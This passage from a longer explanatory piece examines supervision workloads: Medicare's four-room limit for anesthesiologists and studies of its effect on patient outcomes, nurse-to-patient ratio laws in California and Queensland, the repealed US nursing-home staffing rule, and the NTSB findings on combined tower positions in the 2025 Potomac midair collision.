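The rule both caps the overseer's workload and lists the overseer's duties, which makes it more specific than most of the mandates described so far. Some of the duties are still vague, since "frequent intervals" could mean every ten minutes or every hour. The anesthesiologist alone also records that she has met the conditions, so her own note may be an auditor's only way to find out that she was late for an induction.

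The rule is a condition of Medicare payment, not a staffing law, so a hospital could give an anesthesiologist six rooms without breaking it, as long as it billed accordingly. Above four cases, the work becomes *medical supervision*, a looser category in which the anesthesiologist doesn't perform all seven services, according to Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*.

Medicare also pays less for supervision. Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims, explains the calculation in its guide *Anesthesia*. A doctor who gives the anesthetic herself earns the base units set for the procedure, plus one unit for every 15 minutes. For a directed case she earns half as much. For a supervised case she earns three units, plus one more if she documents that she was present at induction. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the three units as payment for her involvement before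 surgery.

Suppose that every operation carries five base units and lasts two hours, which adds eight time units.

| What the anesthesiologist does | Units per operation | Total units over the two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one anesthetic herself | 13 | 13 |
| Directs two | 6.5 | 13 |
| Directs three | 6.5 | 19.5 |
| Directs four | 6.5 | 26 |
| Supervises five, present at each induction | 4 | 20 |

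Directing two operations pays the anesthesiologist the same as doing one alone, and directing four pays twice as much. A fifth room would cut her total pay by almost a quarter, and she would need seven to earn more than she does with four. The drop is steeper for long operations, because payment for a supervised case hardly depends on how long it takes. The rule gives her employer a strong reason not to assign her more than four rooms, and almost as strong a reason to assign her all four.

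Medicare's limit also affects patients with other insurance. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, note that many hospitals don't tell staff how a patient is insured, to reduce the risk of substandard care. Those hospitals follow Medicare's rules for all patients. Accreditation rules are stricter for anesthesiologists supervising doctors in training, limiting them to two rooms each, so ratios of three and four apply to teams with nurse anesthetists.

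### Why two rooms can need the same person

Suppose an anesthesiologist directs rooms A and B, and both have a patient scheduled for 7:30. An induction keeps her busy for about 22 minutes. If both patients arrive on time, the second waits until 7:52, a colleague steps in, or the nurse anesthetist begins without her. The hospital can avoid this by scheduling room B for 7:55. But scheduling could not prevent the patient in A from having trouble breathing at 9:40, just as the patient in B wakes up.

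Now suppose that each room needs her for 20% of the day, at random times that have nothing to do with the other rooms.

| Rooms | Average demand on her time | Share of the day when two or more rooms need her | Minutes in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 4% | 19 |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | 18% | 87 |

Going from two rooms to four doubles the demand on an anesthesiologist's time but multiplies the overlap by about 4.5, because two rooms form only one pair that can need her at the same time, while four rooms form six. A manager who looked only at average demand might conclude that an anesthesiologist with two rooms was idle for more than half the day and could easily take another.

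If 12 anesthesiologists shared 24 rooms and could help one another in any of them, random demand at this level would exceed what they could cover only about 0.02% of the time. But demand in hospitals isn't random, because most operating rooms start at about the same time in the morning.

Epstein and Dexter measured the effect with a year of computer records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They counted a patient as in a critical part of the anesthetic during induction and emergence, while staff placed certain lines or turned the patient over, and when vital signs crossed danger thresholds, such as blood oxygen below 90% for two minutes. They then looked for *supervision lapses*, which they defined as periods of at least five minutes when more patients were in a critical part than there would have been anesthesiologists to attend them.

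At least one lapse would have occurred on 35% of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. The study didn't include Medicare's limit of four rooms per anesthesiologist, but the figure could hardly be lower than for three, since six anesthesiologists can't cover 24 rooms better than eight can.

These figures are for the whole group of rooms, so they don't mean that 99% of patients went without an anesthesiologist. They are probably too low in one respect, because Epstein and Dexter assumed that any free anesthesiologist could take over any case. In practice, a colleague may not know a complicated patient or feel qualified to perform a particular nerve block.

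Critical moments peaked at or before 8 a.m. on at least 96% of days. When Epstein and Dexter left out that early period, lapses at one anesthesiologist per three rooms fell to 14% of days, so staggered starts could prevent many of them. But once the researchers included the staff who relieve others for lunch and other breaks, the figure rose to 62%, compared with 2% at one per two rooms. A hospital that moved to three rooms per anesthesiologist would need extra people to cover breaks, which would use up some of its savings.

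Leading anesthesiologists objected to the word "lapse". Abouleish and Stead, who worked on practice management for the American Society of Anesthesiologists, wrote in a letter to the journal that the study had found potential overlaps, not failures of care. The study didn't record where the anesthesiologists were, and in practice a team may delay one induction until somebody is free. The society's officers complained that the term covered events as different as a patient waiting a few minutes to go to sleep and a patient deteriorating under anesthesia.

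The 35% and 99% figures are weak evidence of danger. Dangerous vital signs accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes, so most of the conflicts were over planned steps, many of which could wait. Epstein and Dexter wrote mostly about late starts, and argued that a hospital moving from two rooms per anesthesiologist to three would have to accept delays, stagger its schedule or bring in more anesthesiologists early in the day.

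But a team can hide the conflict by starting induction without the anesthesiologist instead of waiting for her. Waiting delays the operation, which annoys the surgeon and shows up in the hospital's statistics. An induction without her usually goes well, and the hospital has no evidence that she was absent unless someone records it.

Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought that an anesthesiologist needed only to be immediately available, not in the room, for a straightforward induction by an experienced nurse anesthetist. The society's officers called this hearsay that didn't reflect the American standard of care. If the colleagues are right, many of the conflicts are harmless and Medicare requires more than is needed for safety. Researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes to find out.

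### Outcomes at 23 hospitals

The largest comparison is *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022). Its final analysis covered 578,815 adult inpatients who had major operations other than heart surgery at 23 American hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017.

Anesthesiologists sign in and out of each case electronically, so the researchers could work out how many operations a patient's anesthesiologist was covering at each moment, and average this over the patient's operation. If she covered two rooms for the first hour and four for the next two hours, the patient's figure would be:

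(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3

Burns and colleagues then sorted patients into four groups by this average and used *propensity score matching* to make the groups comparable. The method uses each patient's records to estimate how likely they were to be in a given group, then compares patients with similar likelihoods who were in different groups. The researchers matched on characteristics of the patient, the operation and the hospital.

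A bad outcome was death within 30 days or at least one of six kinds of major complication: cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious. The comparison group was patients whose anesthesiologist covered more than one operation and up to two.

| Average number of operations at once | Patients | Death or major complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
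| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | Comparison group |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

An odds ratio of 1.15 means the odds of a bad outcome were 15% higher. Because these outcomes are uncommon, the risk was also about 15% higher.

If the overlap caused the 0.69 percentage point difference between 5.06% and 5.75%, it led to about one extra bad outcome for every 145 patients in the highest group. On the same assumption, it led to about one for every 526 in the middle group. Because the middle group had far more patients, the total numbers of extra bad outcomes were similar, roughly 410 in the middle group and 460 in the highest.

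Suppose an operation lasts three hours and an anesthesiologist costs $250 an hour. Her time costs $187.50 per patient if she covers four rooms and $375 if she covers two. If moving from four rooms to two prevents one bad outcome in 145 operations, preventing each one costs about $27,000. That would be cheap for preventing a death but might not be for preventing a brief urinary complication, so a hospital would need to know which outcomes the change prevents to judge whether it is worth the money.

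### Did the overlap cause the harm?

Burns and colleagues observed hospital practice and did not assign the ratios, so the patients in the highest-ratio group may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed.

That difference could lead the study to understate harm as well as overstate it. Sachin Kheterpal, a Michigan anesthesiologist who worked on the study, said in the university's statement that his profession had long thought an anesthesiologist should cover four rooms only when it seemed safe. If schedulers follow this advice and notice frailty that the records don't capture, they will assign the healthiest patients to the busiest anesthesiologists. The true effect would then be larger than the study found.

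However, an anesthesiologist may be covering four operating rooms because the whole hospital is stretched that day. The surgeons may be hurrying, and the wards may be short of nurses, a shortage that can itself affect patients. Complications would then rise with the number of rooms per anesthesiologist even if she gave each patient everything they needed.

Suppose a hidden factor doubles a patient's risk, and 10% of patients in the comparison group have it. To explain the whole gap between 5.06% and 5.75%, 25% of patients in the highest group, three to four operations, would have to have it. That would be a large imbalance to remain after matching, but it is possible, because a bad day at a hospital can affect every patient there. For the smaller gap, at two to three operations, 14% would be enough. The finding for three to four operations is therefore more convincing.

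The data on complications came from diagnosis codes that hospitals enter when patients leave. These codes can fail to distinguish a complication of surgery from an illness the patient already had, and some hospitals record minor problems more thoroughly than others. If these errors are equally common in all groups, they mostly make a real effect look smaller. But they could create a false effect if the hospitals that use higher ratios also code more thoroughly.

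Hospitals differ in how they staff operations. The University of Michigan said that its hospitals rarely have one anesthesiologist cover four rooms, so most patients in the highest-ratio group must have come from other hospitals. Matching on a hospital's recorded characteristics doesn't balance everything else that affects patients, such as how quickly ward nurses spot a problem. Comparing patients at different ratios within the same hospital would remove many of these differences, but not those between busy and quieter days.

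If overlap is harmful, the 48,555 patients whose anesthesiologist covered only their operation should have done best. The university puts the rate of bad outcomes across all four groups at 5.19%, which, combined with the rates for the other three groups, implies about 4.8% for this one. The estimate is rough because the group rates are adjusted for risk and the overall rate may not be. If it is about right, outcomes got worse at each step from one operation to four. That fits a causal effect, but also any hidden problem that gets worse as staffing gets tighter.

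A team still cared for these patients. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*, the study excluded operations in which an anesthesiologist gave the anesthetic alone, so it can't show whether a team is safer or more dangerous than a single doctor. It also excluded operations in which doctors in training did a quarter or more of the work.

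The study prompted three letters in *JAMA Surgery* in May 2023, and Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023) replied to them. Kheterpal had already said that other researchers needed to replicate the finding, but no replication of similar size seems to have appeared by October 2026.

A more informative study would use the conflicts that Epstein and Dexter counted. An average of three operations can mean three rooms throughout, or two rooms for half of the operation and four for the rest. The average also doesn't show whether anyone else needed the anesthesiologist while this patient was being anesthetized. Researchers could take patients with the same average at the same hospital, and compare those whose critical moments overlapped with another patient's to those who had no overlap. If the overlaps caused the harm, patients who had them should do worse. If both groups did equally badly, an overstretched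 hospital would be the likelier explanation.

Hospitals that already use both two and three rooms per anesthesiologist could run a trial, choosing between the two ratios at random each day and staggering the start times on half of the days. With bad outcomes at 5.06% and 5.25%, the trial would need several hundred thousand patients to detect the difference reliably. It would need far fewer patients to detect differences in missed inductions and slow responses to emergencies.

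### Surgeons with two operations

Surgeons also run operations in parallel. Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit (2022), in *Double trouble with double-booking*, describe how a senior surgeon completes the critical parts of one operation while junior surgeons begin the less critical parts of another next door. The aim is to avoid idle time between patients. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston paid more than $33 million in settlements over the practice, without admitting liability.

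*With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (Harvard Gazette, 2019) describes a 2019 *JAMA* study of more than 60,000 operations, which found that overlapping operations didn't increase deaths or complications overall. However, they were associated with more of both among patients at high risk because of age or existing illness, and among patients having coronary bypass surgery. Overlapping operations also took about half an hour longer on average, so surgeons saved time partly by taking more of the patient's and the rest of the team's.

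This study and that of Burns and colleagues compare different things, which may be why their overall results seem to conflict. A senior surgeon can plan to be present for the critical part of each operation, and a junior can often pause until she arrives. An anesthesiologist may have up to four patients, any of whom can suddenly stop getting enough oxygen. The anesthesia study was also much larger, so it could detect smaller differences.

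An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose that 10% of patients are at high risk, and overlap raises their complication rate from 20% to 23% while everyone else's stays at 5%. The overall rate rises only from 6.5% to 6.8%, which researchers could easily mistake for chance. In anesthesia, the one extra bad outcome per 145 patients may likewise combine a negligible risk for healthy people with a much larger one for frail people. Burns and colleagues also excluded heart surgery, so their result doesn't cover bypass patients, one of the two groups that did worse when surgeons overlapped.

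If most of the risk falls on frail patients, a hospital could safely give one anesthesiologist four rooms of healthy patients having routine operations, with staggered starts, and limit her to one or two rooms when the patients are very ill. Medicare's cap doesn't encourage this, because a healthy 30-year-old and a frail 85-year-old each count as one of the four. Medicare may pay more for a harder procedure through its base units, but she still earns twice as much for directing four frail patients' operations as for directing two. Kheterpal advised patients who are medically complex or having high-risk surgery to ask their anesthesia team how it usually works.

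## Nurse-to-patient ratios set by law

Medicare uses payment rules to limit anesthesiologists to four operations at once, but California limits by law how many patients a hospital may assign to one nurse. The limit on a general ward is five. Many hospitals exceeded it when the law took effect and had to reduce the number of patients per nurse. This change was the reverse of ratio creep, and it lets researchers test whether a workload cap makes patients safer.

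Nurses do far more than oversee, but much of their job is noticing when a patient is getting worse. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) calls nurses "an around-the-clock surveillance system". This is concurrent supervision. Ward patients, unlike patients in an operating room, are often alone between the nurse's visits.

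An extra patient can cut the time a nurse has to watch each patient by more than the ratio suggests. Suppose each patient needs 80 minutes of planned care, such as drugs, dressings and paperwork, in an eight-hour shift. A nurse with four patients has 160 minutes left, or 40 minutes to look in on each. With five patients she has 16 minutes for each, and with six she has none.

### California's limits and later laws

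California's legislature passed the law in 1999 and left the health department to set the ratios. Interested groups proposed limits of three to ten patients per nurse for general wards. The department set the limit at six, starting in January 2004, and Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory nurse staffing ratios and hospital quality* (2009) notes that it fell to five in 2005.

*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) uses a 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses. The table compares California's limits on patients per nurse with the average number of patients nurses had on their last shift, in California and in two states without limits.

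| Type of ward | California's limit | California | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical and surgical | 5 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Children | 4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Cancer | 5 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Psychiatric | 6 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Labour and delivery | 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Most Californian hospitals seem to have obeyed, although 12% of nurses on general wards still had more than five patients.

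The Australian state of Queensland set ratios for 27 public hospitals in July 2016. Their general wards must average one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Oregon at first regulated only how hospitals decided their staffing, then adopted its own ratios in 2023.

Japan pays hospitals more for better-staffed wards instead of capping the ratio. *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules* explains that Japan's top standard used to be two patients per employed nurse. Because nurses work in shifts and take days off, that came to about ten patients for each nurse on duty. In 2006 Japan began counting patients per nurse on each shift and added a stricter standard of seven patients per nurse.

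### Comparing hospitals at one moment

The 2002 study by Aiken and colleagues covered 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. They asked nurses how many patients they had on their last shift, averaged the answers for each hospital, and compared the averages with patient deaths. For each additional patient per nurse, the odds of dying within 30 days were 7% higher (95% confidence interval 3% to 12%).

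The odds of *failure to rescue*, meaning death after a complication, also rose by 7%. This comes closer to measuring how well nurses watch their patients, because complications happen even under good care and someone has to notice them in time.

Aiken and colleagues estimated that having six patients per nurse instead of four would lead to 2.3 more deaths per 1,000 surgical patients. Going from six to four takes two extra nurse-hours per patient per day. If a nurse costs $50 an hour and patients stay five days, preventing one death would cost about $217,000. If only a quarter of the difference in deaths is due to staffing, the cost per death prevented would be about $870,000.

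That uncertainty matters because the study is cross-sectional, meaning it compares different hospitals over the same period. A hospital that employs more nurses may also have better equipment and management. Before any adjustment, the odds of death rose by 14% per additional patient. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced this to 9%, and also adjusting for the hospital's size, teaching status and technology reduced it to 7%. Better data might have reduced it further. But as in the anesthesia study, the estimate could also be too low if hospitals give sicker patients more staff.

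The 2010 comparison has the same weakness. Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse raised the odds of death by 13% in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. They calculated that with California's average staffing, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer.

Those estimates come from differences between hospitals within each state, not from any fall in deaths after California's law. Just under 1% of surgical patients died in each of the three states, before adjusting for how ill they were. These raw rates show no obvious difference between the states, though rounding could hide a relative difference of about 10%.

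### California before and after its law

*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) followed 294 Californian hospitals from 2000 to 2006 and grouped them by how many patients each nurse had on general wards before the law.

| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Average in 2000–2002 | Average in 2005–2006 | Failure to rescue, 2000–2002 | Failure to rescue, 2005–2006 |
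|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 | 4.71 | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 | 4.27 | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 | 3.90 | 16.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The hospitals that reduced their ratios most improved by 2.2 percentage points. Those whose ratios hardly changed improved by 3.3.

The other groups suggest that something besides the law was improving survival across the state. The first group alone would have made the law look like a success. Its rate of failure to rescue fell from 17.7% to 15.5%, exactly the drop expected from 2.35 fewer patients per nurse if each patient fewer lowers the odds by the amount Aiken and colleagues found in 2002.

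Cook and colleagues also used each hospital's distance from the legal limit in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change. This helps separate changes the law forced from changes a hospital made for other reasons, such as taking sicker patients. They again found no significant effect on failure to rescue. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012), the published version, reached the same conclusion.

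The study is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. When Cook and colleagues compared hospitals at a single point in time, each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 0.3-percentage-point higher failure-to-rescue rate. If that relationship held, the extra nurses would have lowered the rate at the 53 hospitals by only 0.7 points. Their average for 2005–2006 had a standard error of 0.8 points, so chance could easily have hidden a drop of that size.

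### Queensland before and after its law

*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared the 27 Queensland hospitals subject to the ratios with 28 others, before the law and two years after. The study included 231,902 patients before the law and 257,253 after.

The odds of death fell by 11% in the ratio hospitals and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though the rise could be due to chance. Each one-patient reduction in a nurse's workload was associated with 7% lower odds of death, fewer readmissions and shorter stays. McHugh and colleagues estimated that the fewer readmissions and shorter stays saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 145 deaths were avoided.

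This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one moment, because a hospital that had always been better managed would have had fewer deaths in both periods. But the government chose which hospitals the law covered, and those hospitals treated many more patients on average than the comparison hospitals. With only two periods, the study can't show whether death rates in the two groups were already diverging. Fewer than a third of the nurses answered each survey, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing figures. Queensland Health, which introduced the ratios, helped pay for the study.

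Staffing probably doesn't explain the whole result. The odds of death in the ratio hospitals ended up about 17% lower relative to the comparison hospitals. At 7% per patient, each nurse would need to have had about 2.5 fewer patients to produce that gap, for example four (the legal average) instead of 6.5. Chance or some other change seems likely to explain the rest.

A third kind of study compares the same ward on different days. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) did this at three English hospitals, so permanent differences between wards could not distort the result. The Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, reports in its research summary, *Research Linking Safe Patient Limits to Patient Safety*, that patient deaths were associated with registered nurse staffing but not with the number of support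 workers or agency nurses.

On balance, having too few nurses probably does cost lives. Whether a law prevents those deaths depends partly on what hospitals do to comply.

### How hospitals respond to a cap

A ward with five nurses and 25 patients meets a limit of five patients per nurse on paper. If one of the nurses is at lunch or running the ward from an office, the other four have more than six patients each on average. In the 2010 survey, 35% of Californian nurses said their hospital had used more relief nurses to cover breaks since the law, which suggests that some hospitals tried to meet the limit throughout the shift.

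The staffing figures that Cook and colleagues used can't separate bedside care from time spent on administration or teaching, so the number of patients per nurse at the bedside may have fallen by less than the reported drop from 7.06 to 4.71. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found that hospitals' own reports showed many more nurses per patient, but two national surveys showed no increase in the number of nurses working in Californian hospitals or in their hours. Part of the reported increase may have come from moving nurses between wards or recording their hours differently. Some of the improvement must have been real, because 42% of Californian nurses said they had fewer patients than before the law, and only 10% said they had more.

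A hospital can also pay for nurses by cutting other staff. About a third of Californian nurses reported less use of unlicensed aides, and 27% reported fewer support staff such as cleaners and clerks. In the earlier example, going from six patients to five frees 80 minutes of a nurse's shift, but losing an aide would use up all of that time if it added 16 minutes of work for each of the five patients. Aiken and colleagues found no evidence that these cuts had increased nurses' workloads, and the English results suggest that replacing aides with registered nurses could still reduce deaths.

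A limit on the average lets some nurses have more patients than the same limit on each nurse would. Queensland requires an average of four patients per nurse by day, which a ward would meet if one nurse had two patients and another had six. Six of those eight patients would share a nurse with five others, so on average a patient's nurse would have five patients.

Hospitals can also use *virtual nursing*, in which a remote nurse does admission paperwork or watches patients by video. This could give the nurse on the ward more time to watch her patients, and the video may show a fall that she would miss from another room. But if the law let hospitals count the remote nurse towards the ratio, they could give the ward nurse more patients, even though only she can turn a patient over or start oxygen.

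California's rule had weak enforcement at first. According to Cook and colleagues, the state could make a hospital write a plan to fix a violation, but it couldn't impose a fine or a deadline. Hospitals still substantially reduced the number of patients per nurse.

Cook and colleagues also suggest that extra nurses may help only if the hospital does other things well too. For example, a nurse who notices at 3 a.m. that a patient is getting worse still needs a doctor who comes when she calls.

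### The American nursing-home rule

In 2024, CMS adopted the first national minimum staffing levels for American nursing homes. According to GIV Healthcare's *CMS repeals 2024 nursing home staffing mandate*, homes had to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. A registered nurse also had to be in the building at all times.

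A home can meet a daily average with few workers at night. It would have met the total of 3.48 hours with one worker for every five residents for 16 hours and one for every 28 during the other eight. The round-the-clock nurse would have helped, but one nurse might be responsible for a hundred people.

The staffing minimums never took effect. Two federal courts found that CMS had exceeded its authority (Span, *These 3 policy moves are likely to change health care*). In July 2025, Congress barred enforcement until the end of September 2034. CMS then withdrew the minimums in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which took effect on 2 February 2026. The older federal rule, which requires a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day, still applies.

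Nursing homes' main objection was that they couldn't find the staff. The American Health Care Association, a trade group that sued over the rule, told Span that homes would have needed 100,000 more caregivers "that simply don't exist". It warned that some homes would have had to turn residents away or close. Supporters cited an estimate by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule could have saved 13,000 lives a year. If homes had closed, some of the people they turned away might have received worse care elsewhere, and any resulting deaths would have to be subtracted from the 13,000.

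The shortage results partly from working conditions. In the 2002 hospital survey, 43% of nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied planned to leave within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither. Lighter workloads might therefore keep some nurses in their jobs, but a home would have to find the extra staff first.

California's experience suggests that a minimum can increase staffing even when many homes miss it. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) examines the state's 2018 increase in its minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours. Compared with homes in neighbouring states, Californian homes increased total nursing time by 4.8%. About 90% met the new total, but only about 70% met a separate minimum for aides.

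New York also requires an average of 3.5 hours. London Business News' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect*, a promotional article that draws on trade press reports, reports that roughly half of homes fall short. The state issued its first fines in 2026, four years after the law took effect, and has fined 45 homes more than $8 million in total.

The federal repeal fits Hacker's account of organised groups blocking an update to an old policy. The New Republic's *Trump Screwed Over Nursing Homes After Essentially Accepting Bribes* cites a New York Times report that nursing-home executives gave about $4.8 million to a pro-Trump campaign group, starting in August 2025. Some of the largest donors met the president that month and asked for the repeal. The White House dismissed the claims of corruption and called the repeal a "commonsense" decision. Congress had blocked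 the rule before the donations began, so the donations can't explain why it never took effect.

CMS has turned to recruitment instead. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS revives nursing home staffing campaign after scrapping 24-hour rule* describes loan repayments and stipends for nurses who agree to work for three years in a nursing home or a state oversight agency. The campaign addresses the shortage directly, but a home that recruits more nurses doesn't have to assign fewer residents to each nurse.

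After the repeal, states still had to report how much of nursing homes' Medicaid income was spent on pay for care staff. In November 2026, CMS proposed dropping that requirement too, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Proposes Rule to Reduce Nursing Home and Health Care Burdens* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, argued that the figure could mislead because homes also have other legitimate costs. Without the figure, though, the public would find it harder to tell whether a home that says it can't afford more staff is spending the money on something else.

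## Air traffic controllers working combined positions

In an airport control tower, a supervisor may merge two controllers' jobs and give both to one of them, which controllers call *combining positions*. One person's workload can therefore jump within a minute, whereas a legal limit on patients per nurse holds for the whole shift. Combining positions is a form of concurrent supervision and was one of several causes of the deadliest American air accident in more than 20 years.

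### Who does what in a tower

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport divides the work in its tower:

- The ground controller directs aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways.
- The local controller handles the runways and keeps landing and departing planes apart.
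- The helicopter controller keeps passing helicopters clear of those planes.
- The assistant local controller watches the sky and the radar, and warns the local controller of conflicts.
- The operations supervisor runs the room and decides which positions to combine.

Two further positions deal mainly with flight plans, and the tower routinely gave both to one person.

Combining positions makes sense when traffic is light. If one helicopter passes every half hour, a separate helicopter controller has almost nothing to do, and boredom also leads to errors. Separate controllers also have to coordinate whenever a helicopter crosses the path of a landing plane. One Washington controller told investigators that he preferred to work both positions when there were few helicopters, because it spared him the "back and forth" and helped him build a fuller picture of the traffic. Another valued having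 a second person watch the traffic when the positions were staffed separately. A third said that combining them forced a controller to keep dividing their attention.

The tower's written procedures normally called for a separate helicopter controller from 10 a.m. to 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. But the supervisor could combine helicopter control with local control after considering seven factors, including weather, staffing and traffic. The procedures didn't set a number of aircraft at which the supervisor had to separate the positions.

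The tower's rules on combining positions had also become looser. The 2020 version called for a separate helicopter controller for 81 hours a week, and the 2024 version for 71.5, although the later version covered more of the weekday evening. In June 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the two positions, and in June 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why.

### The collision of 29 January 2025

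At 8:48 p.m. on a Wednesday, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

One controller was working both local and helicopter control. The two positions were combined at 3:40 that afternoon and had separate controllers for only about 80 minutes all day. The table shows how many aircraft the controller was handling at five moments before the collision.

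| Time before the collision | Planes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the agency's full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. He told investigators he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. He thought about asking for a separate helicopter controller, but then a helicopter left the area and the work seemed manageable again. He said he would have asked if he had received two more helicopters.

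In the last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio transmissions, about one every four seconds, which took up 72 of the 120 seconds. Dividing the other 48 seconds equally among the 12 aircraft would have given each one four seconds. He could look at one aircraft while talking to another, so this wasn't a strict limit, but according to research Homendy cites, radio calls pull a controller's attention towards the aircraft involved. He was responsible for all 12 aircraft but had no contact with six of them in those two minutes.

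About five minutes before the collision, the controller had asked the airliner to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1 to leave more room for departures. The new approach took it across a helicopter route along the river. Three minutes later, he told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot answered that he had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, which means that the pilot becomes responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft. The controller agreed. Several airliners were approaching in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor had probably picked out the wrong one.

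An automatic conflict alert went off in the tower 26 seconds before impact. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch as he said this, blocking the words "pass behind". The controller never warned the airliner's crew. The NTSB found that a standard safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn or climb, could have let either crew avoid the collision.

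### Losing track of what happens next

The NTSB explains the controller's mistake partly as a loss of *situation awareness*. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides this into three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. The controller knew about both aircraft and that their paths crossed, but he failed at the third level by wrongly expecting the airliner to land before the helicopter reached the approach path.

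In her presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) gives two reasons why the controller might not have corrected this sooner. People find it hard to notice a conflict that develops slowly, particularly at night. Visual separation had also worked so often that he had come to expect it to, which made a failure harder to spot when he was busy.

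With separate staffing, the local controller would have been handling seven planes 90 seconds before the collision, and a colleague would have been handling the five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter crew "might have received" a better and earlier warning in that case.

That caution seems right. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs that could collide. Separating the seven planes from the five helicopters leaves 31 pairs within the groups and 35 pairs of a plane and a helicopter. The collision involved one of those 35, and both controllers would still have had to watch for it. But the helicopter controller would have had only five aircraft to direct, and no landings or take-offs to handle. Most of the 66 pairs were never close, so the count illustrates how the work divides but doesn't measure the danger.

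Combining the positions also gave the assistant more to do, because she had to monitor the helicopter radio. She was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the controller called the crew for the last time. The NTSB said she should have left the notes until later and watched the aircraft.

### Enough people to separate the positions

Five certified controllers were on duty that evening. Three of them, along with a trainee, were on a break outside the control room. The tower had fewer staff overall than its target, but the NTSB found that enough were present that evening. It concluded that understaffing did not cause the decision to combine the positions, and that the supervisor had people available to separate them.

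He didn't think he needed to. He told investigators that combining the positions was "standard" and that the tower was working only one helicopter at a time in the last hour, but the counts show at least three helicopters at each moment in the table. He rated the traffic's complexity as 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, while the local controller rated it 3 or 4 and the assistant rated it 4.

Tiredness may explain part of the difference. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours without leaving the control room, the last two and a half as supervisor. The NTSB judged that this probably made him less alert. Under the controllers' union agreement, nobody should control traffic for more than two hours without a break, but the agreement doesn't cover supervisors.

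He also had no explanation of how to weigh the seven factors, and the tower had no guidance on when an overloaded controller should ask for help. The NTSB concluded that a risk assessment tool would probably have helped him. It also found that dropping the log made supervisors less likely to think about the risks before combining the positions. Investigators couldn't establish why the positions were combined that afternoon because nobody had recorded a reason.

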